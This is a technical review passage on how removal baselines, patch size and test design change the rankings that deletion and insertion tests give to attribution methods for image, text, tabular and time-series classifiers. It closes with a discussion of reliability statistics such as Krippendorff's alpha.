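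They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of method pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Like Spearman's rho, it runs from −1 to 1. For pixel flipping on a ResNet-50, every value was below 0.9 and the lowest were below 0.2. Twelve maps form 66 pairs, so if all twelve are included, a tau below 0.2 means at least 27 pairs changed order. This is far less agreement than the correlations from Gevaert and colleagues suggest, and the tau values are more relevant for anyone who wants to know which method ranks first.

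The replacement also changed how strongly different tests correlated, and so whether they appeared to measure the same thing. One test adds features in order of increasing importance and checks how often the class probability rises. Its correlation with pixel flipping was −0.67 with white as the replacement and −0.01 with random values drawn from the image's own range.

The names of replacements hide some of these differences. Stassin and colleagues used "random" for values between 0 and 1, and "uniform" for values between the lowest and highest in the image or patch. They also standardised their images. If the replacement happened after this step, "random" covers only colours from the average up to one standard deviation brighter, while "uniform" covers the whole range from dark to bright. Gevaert and colleagues also drew random values from 0 to 1 for standardised data. Random replacements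 in different papers can therefore differ in average brightness as well as texture, and in a linear model the average alone can determine the ranking.

### Single pixels and patches

Stassin and colleagues ran a second deletion test, called selectivity, with the same network, photographs, maps and replacements. It removed patches of 14×14 pixels instead of sorting individual pixels. The rankings under the four replacements agreed closely in this test, with tau above 0.85 in every comparison.

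The difference probably arises because gradient-based maps often give their highest scores to isolated pixels spread over the image. Replacing these pixels leaves a pattern of dots, and the contrast between each dot and its neighbours depends on the replacement value. White dots, for example, stand out on a dark dog but almost vanish on snow. Replacing a patch hides a whole piece of the object, such as an ear, so the result depends more on the lost content. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022), which ran pixel flipping on six methods with zeros and with random noise, also attributes falling scores to both the isolation of pixels and the loss of information. Stassin and colleagues add that gradient-based methods will usually outperform the others because their maps are sparser. They suggest using the test only to compare methods whose maps look alike.

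A stable ranking is not necessarily correct. On ResNet-50, both pixel flipping and selectivity gave the random control map a good rank. A test that did so under every replacement value would produce a consistent ranking that has little to do with what the network uses.

Blücher and colleagues divided each image into 25, 100, 500 or 5,000 patches and used five replacements, ranging from the dataset mean to the diffusion model. They tested each combination on two versions of ResNet-50, for a total of 40 setups, using 100 ImageNet photographs. In each setup, they ranked five attribution methods (saliency, saliency averaged over noisy copies, integrated gradients, gradient times input and LRP) and a random control. The 40 setups produced 17 different rankings under MoRF and 23 under LeRF.

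These totals overstate the effect of the replacement, because the patch size and the network changed as well. To separate the influences, Blücher and colleagues gave each setup a score for how closely its ranking matched the most common one, with more weight on the top places. They then correlated this score with each setting:

| Setting | MoRF | LeRF |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patches | 0.57 | 0.53 |
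| Replacement | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Network | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Setups in random order (typical size) | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The number of patches matters at least as much as the replacement. The figures for the replacement are also somewhat inflated. Replacements have no natural order, so Blücher and colleagues tried every order of the five and kept the highest correlation. They did not do this for patch counts, which have a natural order.

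Although the figure for the network is small, the two versions of ResNet-50, which differ only in their training, respond very differently to deletion. The standard version quickly loses confidence when patches of the dataset's mean colour cover part of the image. The newer version, trained on heavily altered images, still confidently predicts the right class when much of the image is covered. Blücher and colleagues conclude that it has learned to ignore flat patches. Replacing pixels with the dataset mean therefore disrupts the standard version much more than the newer one, and a ranking obtained this way on an older network may not hold for a more recently trained one.

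The random control consistently outperformed established methods, under both MoRF and LeRF, in setups where the class probability fell quickly under random removal. In the setups where it fell most slowly, the MoRF rankings were fully consistent. Much of the disagreement among the 17 MoRF rankings therefore comes from tests in which the network fails regardless of which patches are removed first.

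### Why insertion looks stable

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tried more removal baselines than any of the studies above. They used eleven: 

- zero, the dataset's mean colour, its median colour, the average colour of the image, and one randomly chosen colour;
- noise from a uniform or a normal distribution;
- pixels shuffled across the whole image or within a small area;
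- versions of the image with scrambled frequencies, in which either the strength or the position of the light and dark waves that make up the image is random.

The ResNet-50 experiment covered more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The deletion ranking depended heavily on the replacement value. The insertion ranking, measured on 14,000 explanations, changed much less. A second experiment repeated the comparison on a vision transformer, which splits the image into patches and learns how they relate to each other, with nine replacement values and 6,000 explanations. Deletion was as unreliable on the transformer as on the ResNet-50, and insertion was less stable than on the ResNet-50.

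Picard and colleagues argue against treating insertion as the better test, based on which images contribute most to each test's score. At every step, they measured how unusual the altered image was for the network, using the distance between the network's internal representation of the image and that of the nearest training image. On average, about 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, while most of the deletion score came from images still close to the training data.

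An example with two curves illustrates this division. Suppose a deletion curve starts at 0.9 and reaches zero once the test has replaced 20% of the image. All of the area under the curve then comes from images that are at least 80% intact. Suppose the insertion curve reaches 0.9 once the test has restored 30% of the image, and stays there. Most of its area then comes from images that are between 30% and 100% restored, and many of these still consist largely of replacement values.

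According to Picard and colleagues, insertion starts from an image unlike those the network was trained on and gives the best score to the map that makes the image resemble the training data again in the fewest steps. They think this is why the ranking hardly depends on the removal baseline. The starting image is also not neutral. When they tested a ResNet-50 on images made up entirely of replacement values, it predicted some class with high confidence for most of the baselines they tried.

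Their measurements are good evidence that a stable insertion ranking may be a poor guide to how the network responds to real photographs, but weaker evidence about why the ranking is stable. Canvases of noise and flat colour are both out-of-distribution, but a network could respond to them quite differently, and the ranking of the methods could change as a result. This seems to happen to some degree with the vision transformer. Picard and colleagues suggest that its architecture and training images are responsible, but they did not test this separately.

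Results from the other studies don't settle whether insertion, or its mirror image LeRF deletion, is generally the more stable test. Tomsett and colleagues found the same LeRF ranking on CIFAR-10 under both replacements, but they removed at most 100 of 1,024 pixels. The images remained mostly intact, so the out-of-distribution account cannot explain the agreement. Blücher and colleagues found more distinct rankings under LeRF than under MoRF.

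Gevaert and colleagues also found that scores with the mean and with random values agreed less for insertion (a correlation of 0.54) than for MoRF deletion (0.85). In their formula, insertion stops after the same number of pixels as deletion. If they applied the same 15% limit to both, replacement values filled at least 85% of every image in their insertion test, and the scores would depend strongly on those values. Picard and colleagues restored the whole image. Insertion may therefore look stable in a full-length test on a ResNet-50 and unstable in a short test on another network.

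### Choosing the settings to suit a method

A researcher who knows that rankings depend on the removal baseline could choose one that favours a particular method. Wickstrøm and colleagues treat this as an attack on the evaluation. The attacker may use only settings that are already common in the literature, and looks for those that maximise

$$F_m - \sum_{m' \neq m} F_{m'},$$

where $F_m$ is the score of the favoured method $m$, and the sum runs over the scores of its competitors. A higher value of $F$ is better in this formula. The attacker can gain by raising the favoured method's score, by lowering the others, or both.

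Their MNIST scores show how this works with two replacements. Lower scores are better in that experiment, so each score enters the formula with a minus sign. LRP gets 28.5 with blur and 19.0 with noise, so a supporter of LRP would choose blur. Saliency gets 21.2 with blur and 28.9 with noise, so a supporter of saliency would choose noise. Kernel SHAP also does better with noise, at 21.5 against 17.4, but only comes second. Blücher and colleagues warn that, in principle, an adversary could make a case for any method by choosing the right setup, though with just these two replacements, only LRP and saliency can come first.

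Wickstrøm and colleagues list four settings: the removal baseline, the number of pixels removed in each step, how the test turns the curve into one number, and the scaling of the attribution scores. For the single number, some papers use the area under the curve and others use the correlation between the drops in output and the attribution scores. Wickstrøm and colleagues report large changes in the results across several datasets, methods and networks. However, a search over several settings can find a favourable combination without changing the removal baseline, so the size of these changes does not measure the baseline's influence. The MNIST comparison does measure it, because only the replacement value differs.

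Manipulation of this kind would be hard to detect, because researchers often have to adapt the settings to their data. For example, setting pixels to zero can be reasonable for natural photographs but may change nothing in images with a black background. A paper that uses blur for digits could have a good reason, and a reader who sees only one ranking cannot tell whether the authors also tried noise. Researchers can also produce the same distortion without intending to deceive, if they try several settings while developing a method and keep the one that seems to work.

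### Reversals that recur

Five pairs of methods change order under MoRF in the experiments that name them:

| Pair | Data | Ahead with one replacement | Ahead with another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input and SHAP | CIFAR-10 (Tomsett and colleagues) | Gradient times input, dataset mean | SHAP, random colours |
| LRP and Kernel SHAP | MNIST (Wickstrøm and colleagues) | LRP, blur | Kernel SHAP, noise |
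| LRP and saliency | MNIST (Wickstrøm and colleagues) | LRP, blur | Saliency, noise |
| Integrated gradients and LRP | ImageNet (Blücher and colleagues) | Integrated gradients, training patches | LRP, diffusion |
| Integrated gradients and saliency | ImageNet (Blücher and colleagues) | Integrated gradients, training patches | Saliency, diffusion |

The reversals on CIFAR-10 and MNIST are more alike than the method names suggest. Tomsett and colleagues built their network without bias terms, which makes gradient times input equivalent to one common form of LRP. In both experiments, therefore, a form of LRP ranks above a form of SHAP when the replacement is smooth and below it when the replacement is noise. This is the closest thing to a replicated reversal in these studies, but the two experiments used different versions of SHAP and different smooth replacements, and may have used different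 LRP rules. Two small networks on small images are also a narrow basis for predicting results on a modern classifier.

The reversal between LRP and saliency appears only on MNIST. LRP stayed ahead of saliency in all four ImageNet rankings, but none of those used noise or blur as the replacement, so the two results don't conflict. The reversals involving integrated gradients appear only in the experiment by Blücher and colleagues, in rankings based on 100 photographs. They occur in both removal orders, in opposite directions, which fits the explanation that one replacement leaves too little room under MoRF and the other too little under LeRF.

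Changing the removal order changed which method ranked first on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 this happened with both replacements, and the removal order affected the ranking more than the replacement did. Using random colours moved SHAP above gradient times input, whereas least-relevant-first removal (LeRF) put gradient times input last and an edge filter among the top methods.

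## Experiments on text, tables and time series

Changing the replacement value also reverses rankings on time series, and on one dataset the same reversal appears with two different networks. There is little direct evidence for text. The most direct experiment uses a small language model, and its result depends on how that model was trained. For tables, the closest study varies the reference input of the attribution methods instead of the replacement value in the deletion test, so it doesn't show whether the replacement value changes the ranking.

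### Ways to remove a word

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words). It turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding and keeps track of the token's position. Attention layers then let each position draw information from the others. An experimenter can therefore remove a word from the text, from the embeddings or from the attention layers. Suppose a sentiment classifier reads "The film was not good" and the test removes "not":

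| Removal | What the transformer receives |
|---|---|
| Zero embedding | Five positions, the fourth filled with zeros, which is not the embedding of any ordinary word |
| Mask token | Five positions, the fourth holding the symbol that models such as BERT learn to fill in during pretraining |
| Unknown or padding token | Five positions, the fourth holding the symbol for unrecognised text or the filler that lengthens short texts |
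| Cutting the word out | Four tokens, "The film was good", with "good" moved from fifth place to fourth |
| Hiding the word from attention | The original five positions, but the others cannot draw information from the fourth |
| Sampling from a language model | Several complete sentences, such as "The film was very good", whose predictions the experimenter averages |

Deleting "not" from a negative review such as "The film was not good" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, so it adds evidence for a positive review as well as removing evidence for a negative one. Sampling a replacement word can also reverse the meaning, but it can restore the original word too. If eight of ten samples produce positive sentences that the classifier scores at 0.9 for positive sentiment, and two restore "not" and score 0.1, the average is 0.74. A mask token leaves the meaning open, so the prediction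 depends on how the classifier handles the token.

### Text classifiers

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared all of these options except the unknown and padding tokens. They trained BERT and the related model RoBERTa, with ten random seeds each, to classify the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) and to judge whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI). They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens. Every option removed the same tokens, so they took differences in accuracy as a sign of how far each replacement moved the inputs from the training data.

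Hiding tokens from attention and using mask tokens preserved accuracy best. With BERT on SST-2, zero embeddings were up to 10.45 percentage points worse than mask tokens, and sampling was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best option. Sampling may also have lowered accuracy because sampled words can point to the wrong class, even when the new sentence looks natural. None of these figures compares attribution methods.

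Hase and colleagues also reject the usual complaint that nobody can tell whether lost information or an unfamiliar input caused a drop in confidence. They argue that the cause is clear for one trained model, because the experimenter changed the features and the output moved. They object instead that the output on unfamiliar inputs depends on the random seed and training settings, whereas people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. In their example, a classifier is trained on single words. Masking the only word always produces the same input, a lone mask token, which never appeared in the sentiment training data, so every importance score depends on an output that the model had no data to learn.

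One proposal is to add a second copy of each text to the training batches, with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy on unreduced test texts by 0.7 points on average across six datasets. For BERT on SNLI, it raised accuracy on the reduced texts by up to 22.9 points and almost erased the differences between the four replacements tested.

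When they went on to rank eight attribution methods, they used only attention hiding, so the experiment does not show whether another replacement would change the order. It does show that the order can depend on the added training. One of their two scores, sufficiency, keeps 5% to 50% of the tokens and measures how far confidence falls, much like an insertion test that stops early. On SNLI, LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on partly hidden texts, rose from seventh place to fourth. It overtook Anchors, a method that looks for a set of words that almost always preserves the prediction:

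| Method | Sufficiency, ordinary training | Sufficiency, with reduced texts |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | **11.93** | 30.96 |
| LIME | 20.00 | **27.08** |

Lower scores are better, and the 95% confidence intervals of the two methods do not overlap in either column. On the other four datasets in the main comparison, no method moved by more than two places. The second score, comprehensiveness, is computed by removing 5% to 50% of the tokens instead, much like MoRF deletion. By this score, only one pair of methods swapped places on SNLI, and they ended half a point apart. This difference between the two scores is plausible because comprehensiveness leaves most of the text in place, so familiarity with heavily reduced texts should matter less.

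A search procedure won all ten comparisons on sufficiency. It tries many sets of tokens and keeps the set with the best test score, hiding the other tokens from attention just as the test does. Covert and colleagues showed a similar advantage on a handwritten digit, where a test that replaced missing pixels with zeros favoured the explanation that also used default values. Integrated gradients lacked this advantage in the experiment by Hase and colleagues, because its reference input was a row of mask tokens. It came last on SNLI with ordinary training, but might have ranked higher in a test that used mask tokens.

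### Generative language models

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, directly compared the rankings of attribution methods under different replacements. They fine-tuned one version of Gemma-2b, a small generative model, for each classification task and used an instruction-tuned version as released. For each text, they replaced the 10% of tokens that an attribution method ranked highest, then the top 20%, and so on, stopping when the model changed its answer or at 50%. Methods that needed fewer replaced tokens ranked higher.

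Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh compared seven replacements: deleting the tokens, substituting the unknown token, substituting a mask token, hiding the tokens from attention, and using each of three "editors", language models that rewrite the masked words to fit a different label. For each of 200 film-review sentences, they ranked the attribution methods under every replacement and calculated Spearman's correlation between the rankings. All seven replacements gave similar rankings with the fine-tuned model, but with the instruction-tuned model only the rankings from the three editors matched closely, and the other correlations were low. Results on two further datasets were similar.

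They attribute the disagreement to unfamiliar inputs. To check for these, they counted altered texts that the model found less likely than 99% of the originals:

| Replacement | Fine-tuned model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown token | 0.6–3.4% | 97–100% |
| Mask token | 0–0.5% | 93–100% |
| Attention hiding | 0–0.1% | 63–81% |
| Cutting tokens out | 0.3–2.3% | 20–84% |
| Three editors | 0.4–2.4% | 0.7–10.9% |

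The ranges cover six attribution methods on the film reviews. Hiding tokens from attention was one of the two best options for BERT, but in most cases it produced out-of-distribution inputs for the instruction-tuned model.

The pattern fits the explanation, but the editors also differ from the other replacements in what they are told to do. Each editor receives the label it should steer the text towards, and Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained all three for this task on the same kind of examples. Their agreement may partly reflect this shared goal. The editors also do not always agree on the winner. Averaged over 200 texts, the method that needed the fewest tokens was:

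| Task and model | Pythia-1.4B editor | Pythia-2.8B editor | GPT-J editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, instruction-tuned | Erasure | Erasure | Gradient norm |
| News topics, fine-tuned | Erasure | Erasure | Gradient times input |
| News topics, instruction-tuned | Random order | Random order | Kernel SHAP |

Erasure occludes one token at a time with zeros, and gradient norm uses the size of the gradient. The winner's lead ranges from 0.1 to 1.7 percentage points, without confidence intervals, so some of the changes of winner may be due to chance. In the last row, a random order ranks above every attribution method under two editors, which casts more doubt on the comparison than the change of winner does.

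Other work on generative models addresses replacement but doesn't compare rankings of methods in this way. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) hides tokens from attention because deleting them would shift the positions of the remaining tokens and require retokenizing the text. *ReAGent* (2024) varies the replacement inside its own attribution method, where random words or words of the same part of speech did not give consistently higher faithfulness than words predicted by a language model.

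*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that Value Zeroing, an attribution method that measures the effect of zeroing features, should in theory set the upper limit in tests that track the model's probability. The paper instead counts how often the prediction changes, which may weaken this advantage. Even in tests that track probability, Value Zeroing may not set that limit, because scoring each token alone, as occlusion also does, guarantees only the best first removal.

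### Tables

Zero is often a meaningful value in a table. If a column codes four categories as 0, 1, 2 and 3, setting it to zero assigns the row to the first category instead of removing the information. Haug, Zürn and colleagues use a similar example in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021) to argue that the choice of replacement value should depend on the data.

The experiment used five datasets: movement sensor readings, credit card fraud, crime in US communities, spam emails, and criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. It used six reference inputs to test integrated gradients, DeepLIFT (which compares activations with those for a reference input), DeepSHAP and Kernel SHAP. The deletion test replaced the top-ranked features with random noise and tracked the F1 score, a measure of accuracy suited to classes of unequal size. Because the test used only this type of replacement,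 it cannot show whether another type would reverse the ranking of the methods.

Haug and colleagues show that a method's score depends on its reference input. A constant, a blurred copy of the row, values drawn around the original ones, and the average over training rows all did well. Uniform random values, and the row furthest from the one being explained, often did no better than a random order. On photographs, by contrast, uniform noise had been among the better reference inputs. They suggest that uniform values are a poor fit for the uneven distributions of tabular data. The constant and the training average may perform alike partly because the continuous columns were standardised, which makes their average zero.

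The scores also matter for comparisons between methods, because one method can beat another just by being given a better reference input. But Haug and colleagues ran Kernel SHAP on a different type of model from the other three methods, and they report their results as curves without ranking the methods.

*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) reports two sets of deletion results for SHAP and LIME on freight data. Deleting the top five features changed the predicted probabilities by 18.3 percentage points for SHAP and 16.3 for LIME in one set, and by 19.3 and 17.9 in the other. Deleting random features changed them by about 5 or 6 points. SHAP ranks above LIME in both sets, but these figures do not isolate the effect of the replacement value.

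### A reversal on time series

A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as a sensor signal, and an attribution method scores each time point. *Visual Explanations with Attributions and Counterfactuals on Time Series Classification* (2023) notes that it is hard to find an uninformative value for such data, which often have no fixed limits. Schlegel and Keim (2023), in *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, tried 16 replacements. For most datasets, none of the replacements changed the predicted class of more than 60% of the series. This figure measures how strongly the replacements affect the predictions, but it doesn't show how they rank the attribution methods.

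In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) report scores that do allow rankings to be compared. They tested five attribution methods on four datasets with two networks, ResNet and InceptionTime. The six replacements were zero, Gaussian noise, uniform noise, a local mean, the original value with its sign flipped, and the series' maximum minus the original value. Their degradation score is the average gap between the LeRF and MoRF curves as the test removes up to half of the series. Scores range from −1 to 1, and higher is better.

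On Wafer, a dataset with two classes, switching from zero to normal noise moved occlusion from first place to last:

| Attribution method | ResNet, zero | ResNet, noise | InceptionTime, zero | InceptionTime, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | **0.138** | −0.164 | **0.278** | −0.204 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.064 | −0.105 | 0.079 | −0.098 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.050 | **0.084** | 0.050 | **0.177** |
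| SmoothGrad | 0.045 | 0.006 | 0.044 | 0.119 |
| Gradient | −0.019 | −0.060 | 0.024 | 0.016 |

Both networks rank the methods in the same order when the replacement value is zero, and they also agree when it is noise, but the rank correlation between the zero and noise orders is −0.6. The series are standardised and the noise matches their mean and spread, so the noise also averages zero. As with random colours on CIFAR-10, the networks must therefore be responding to something other than the average value.

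The reversal occurs in only some of the data. Occlusion ranks first in 37 of the 48 combinations of dataset, network and replacement. On FordA and FordB, it loses first place in only three of 24 combinations, each time by 0.001. On ElectricDevices, it again loses first place with both networks when the replacement is noise, although all five ResNet scores are then within 0.01 of zero, so their order means little.

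### When the replacement favours one class

Baer and colleagues also penalised methods whose scores differ between classes. For two classes with average scores $a$ and $b$, they subtract half the difference from the mean. If the classes are equally large, as in their samples, the result is simply the lower average:

$$\frac{a+b}{2} - \frac{|a-b|}{2} = \min(a,b).$$

On Wafer, the mean and the penalised score together give the score for each class. With ResNet and noise, occlusion has a mean of −0.164 and a penalised score of −0.367, so it scored −0.367 on one class and about 0.04 on the other. Its mean is below zero because of a single class. The split is similar with InceptionTime, at −0.419 and about 0.01. The penalty does not undo the reversal, since occlusion still ranks last with noise on both networks.

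Baer and colleagues suggest that classifiers learn to associate certain values with certain classes, so replacing an important point with such a value can strengthen the prediction instead of weakening it. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes a similar effect in medical imaging, where masking unimportant regions pushes a classifier towards "healthy" even though the tumour remains visible.

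A small example shows how this can change the order of methods. Suppose a classifier reads two sensor values and computes a fault score $F = 3x_1 + x_2 - 2$. It predicts "faulty" if $F$ is positive and "healthy" if $F$ is negative, and the score for "healthy" is $-F$. The faulty series is (0.8, 0.8) and the healthy one is (0.2, 0.2), so each starts with a score of 1.2 for its own class. Method P ranks the first value highest for the faulty series and the second value highest for the healthy series. Method Q does the opposite. The test removes one value and records how far the score for the original class falls:

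| Replacement | Method | Fall, faulty series | Fall, healthy series | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | P | 2.4 | −0.2 | **1.1** |
| 0 | Q | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| 1 | P | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 1 | Q | −0.2 | 2.4 | **1.1** |

Replacing a value with zero removes evidence of a fault and adds evidence of health, so it makes the healthy series look healthier whichever value is replaced. Method P wins with zero because its map is better for the faulty series. When the replacement is one, Q wins because it has the better map for the healthy series. With zero, Q even gets the worse score on the healthy series for correctly picking the first value, which has three times the weight of the second.

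Real classifiers can be similarly one-sided. Baer and colleagues found that, on FordB with InceptionTime and occlusion, all the replacements had little effect on series from one class, while scores for the other class varied widely. An average over both classes then depends mostly on how well a method explains the second class.

Scores can also differ between classes because attribution methods work better on one class. To separate the two causes, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, generated noise series with a pattern inserted at a known place. The classes differed only in the strength or length of the pattern. Attribution maps located the pattern better for the class with the stronger or longer pattern in seven of eight datasets, but deletion scores, averaged over replacement with zeros and with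 normal noise, were better for the other class in six of eight. For individual series, the rank correlation between localisation and deletion scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29 across datasets and classes.

These results compare classes rather than attribution methods, so they do not show another ranking reversal. They also do not prove that the deletion scores are wrong, because a network may recognise a raised section of the signal from its edges alone, and a faithful map would then miss most of the inserted pattern. In the datasets with patterns of different lengths, the test removed 60 time points from one class and 30 from the other, which makes their deletion scores harder to compare.

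## Reliability statistics: how far a ranking can be trusted

Suppose a deletion test compares methods A and B on 10,000 images, and A gets the better score on 55% of them. The standard error of this win rate is $\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45 / 10{,}000}$, or about half a percentage point, so A's win rate is about ten standard errors above a tie, too far to be plausibly due to chance. But A still has a 45% chance of getting the worse score on the next image.

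A larger sample makes the win rate more precise but doesn't make it easier to predict which method will win on the next image. With 100 images, the standard error would be five points, and A's lead could easily be due to chance. With a million images, the lead would be a hundred standard errors, but A would still lose on 45% of new images.

*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) reports deletion and insertion tests on 30 sales series. The attribution order clearly beat a random order on average, but individual series departed substantially from that average. The paper therefore claims that the method is faithful across a population of series, not that each explanation is faithful.

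### Images as raters

Tomsett and colleagues borrowed their reliability checks from psychological testing, where researchers also lack a correct answer to compare a score with. Psychologists instead check whether a test gives consistent results, which is necessary for the test to be valid but doesn't show that it measures the right thing.

In the analogy, the network is the person being tested and each attribution method is one test in a set. Each image is a rater who administers the whole set, and the deletion score is the marking scheme. This gives three kinds of reliability:

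- Inter-rater reliability is high if different images rank the methods in the same order.
- Inter-method reliability is high if the scores of different methods rise and fall together from image to image.
- Internal consistency is high if different tests of faithfulness, such as MoRF and LeRF deletion, give similar results for the same method.

Psychologists also check whether a repeated test gives the same score. Tomsett and colleagues left this check out because their network and attribution methods always give the same output for the same image. But the check matters when random colours replace the deleted pixels, because a second run draws new colours and can change the scores.

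### Krippendorff's alpha

The usual measure of inter-rater reliability is Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between images, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image ranks the methods identically and about 0 if the rankings are random. Negative values indicate systematic disagreement.

For complete rankings without ties, the disagreement between two ranks is proportional to the square of their difference. Suppose three methods rank A, B, C on two images and B, A, C on a third. Each pair of images gives one squared difference per method, or nine in total. These add up to 4, so their average, $D_o$, is 4/9. $D_e$, the average squared difference over all pairs of the nine ranks regardless of method, is 1.5. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.444/1.5, or 0.70.

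With many images, alpha is almost exactly the average Spearman correlation between the rankings of two randomly chosen images. When there are only two methods, this correlation is 1 if both images give the same ranking and −1 if they don't. If method A wins on a share $p$ of the images, alpha is then about $(2p-1)^2$. In the opening example, where A wins on 55% of images, alpha is only 0.01.

Tomsett and colleagues calculated alpha for their four attribution methods on CIFAR-10, with and without the Sobel filter, their edge-detecting control map. Besides deletion, they used a single-pixel test, which replaces pixels one at a time and correlates each pixel's attribution score with the resulting drop in output. The deletion figures are for 100 removed pixels:

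| Test | Mean, with Sobel | Random colours, with Sobel | Mean, without Sobel | Random colours, without Sobel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF deletion | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| LeRF deletion | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single pixels | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

They note that researchers often consider an alpha below 0.65 unreliable. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025), a study of emergency braking in cars, uses similar limits for human raters, 0.67 for acceptable agreement and 0.80 for strong agreement. Every value in the table is far below these limits. Small samples are common in such studies but don't explain these low values, since with 10,000 images the 99.9% confidence intervals for MoRF deletion are at most 0.04 wide.

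The limit of 0.65 is strict for this purpose. With two methods, one would have to win on about 90% of images to reach it. An alpha of 0.37 corresponds to a win rate of about 80%, which many people would consider useful for choosing a method, and 0.13 corresponds to 68%. These conversions are exact only for two methods, but they show that alpha can be low even when one method really does win much more often than another.

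Random colours lower alpha considerably under MoRF. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that the random draws add noise to the scores. But random colours raise alpha under LeRF, which noise alone cannot explain and which they found difficult to understand. Alpha also depends on the number of removals. Under MoRF, with the mean as the replacement value and without the Sobel filter, it rises from 0.19 after 20 removals to 0.37 after 100.

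### How a control map inflates alpha

Adding a control map can raise alpha without making the ranking of attribution methods more reliable. Suppose four attribution methods are ranked in a random order on each image, so alpha is 0. If a control map that ranks last on every image is added, its consistent position raises alpha to 0.5, although the order of the four methods is still random.

The highest value in the table, 0.48, includes the Sobel filter, which ranked low more consistently under MoRF than the attribution methods did. The values without the filter, 0.37 and 0.13, are the relevant ones for choosing between attribution methods. A control map is still a useful check, but alpha should be calculated without it.

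Any method that is clearly better or worse than the rest has the same effect. In *LogiStory* (2026), which presents a system for illustrating stories, thirty people rated the visual appeal of eight systems' output, with an alpha of 0.60. When the analysis kept only four systems whose output was easier to tell apart, alpha for the same raters rose to 0.86. Alpha values from two papers are therefore hard to compare if the papers tested different attribution methods.

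### Agreement between methods and between tests

For MoRF deletion, inter-method reliability (the average correlation between two methods' scores across images) was higher than inter-rater reliability (alpha). Without the Sobel filter, inter-method reliability ranged from 0.47 to 0.67, and the choice of replacement affected it much less than it affected alpha. For the single-pixel test, inter-method reliability was 0.13 to 0.18.

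This value can be high even when the maps are poor, because images that lose their class after almost any change raise every method's score. Either kind of reliability can also be high without the other. If A beats B by the same small margin on every image, alpha is 1 whether or not the scores vary between images. If A beats B on half the images and loses on the other half, always by a tiny margin, while both scores vary widely between images, the scores correlate strongly but alpha is about 0.

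For internal consistency, Tomsett and colleagues correlated the scores from different tests for one attribution method at a time. The closest agreement was generally between MoRF deletion with the mean and with random colours (0.58 to 0.77 for the attribution methods), which is unsurprising because both versions remove the same pixels. Correlations between other tests, all with the mean as the replacement, were mostly weaker:

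| Pair of tests | Saliency | Gradient times input | SHAP | Deep Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixels and MoRF | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Single pixels and LeRF | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.22 |
| MoRF and LeRF | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 |

If all the tests measured faithfulness, the first row would be positive and the other two negative, because a high AOPC is bad under LeRF. The negative values in the second row have the expected sign but are too close to zero to indicate much agreement. The values in the third row are positive for all four methods, which means that a map tended to do badly under LeRF on the same images where it did well under MoRF.

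### Later reliability studies

Gevaert and colleagues calculated alpha for 14 attribution methods on eight image datasets and found low values for most tests. Alpha was generally highest on MNIST and FashionMNIST, which contain small greyscale images, but it did not fall steadily as images became larger. No group of tests was the most consistent on every dataset, though insertion had a clearly lower alpha than other tests on almost every dataset. Different replacements generally gave similar alphas, unlike in the CIFAR-10 experiment by Tomsett and colleagues.

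They conclude that any claim about a whole dataset needs a significance test. They use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which takes the difference between two methods on each image, ranks these differences by size, and checks whether the positive or negative ones dominate. It doesn't assume the scores follow a normal distribution. On the small grey images, most methods beat a random map on nearly all tests. On larger images, different methods beat it on different sets of tests.

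Gevaert and colleagues also recommend a pilot study to choose the tests. In their ImageNet example, they ran every test on 64 images, discarded the tests with an alpha below 0.3, and kept the replacement with the highest alpha for each remaining type of test. This saves computing time, because a consistent test needs fewer images. But it selects only for consistency, and a consistent test can still give the wrong ranking.

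*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) tests attribution methods on mosaics of four photographs arranged in a square, two from the target class and two from other classes. The tests check whether a method's positive scores fall on the target class and its negative scores on the others, without removing any part of the image. On 10,000 ImageNet mosaics, alpha for four methods ranged from 0.49 to 0.85 with a ResNet-50 and from 0.52 to 0.67 with a VGG11, an older network with fewer layers.

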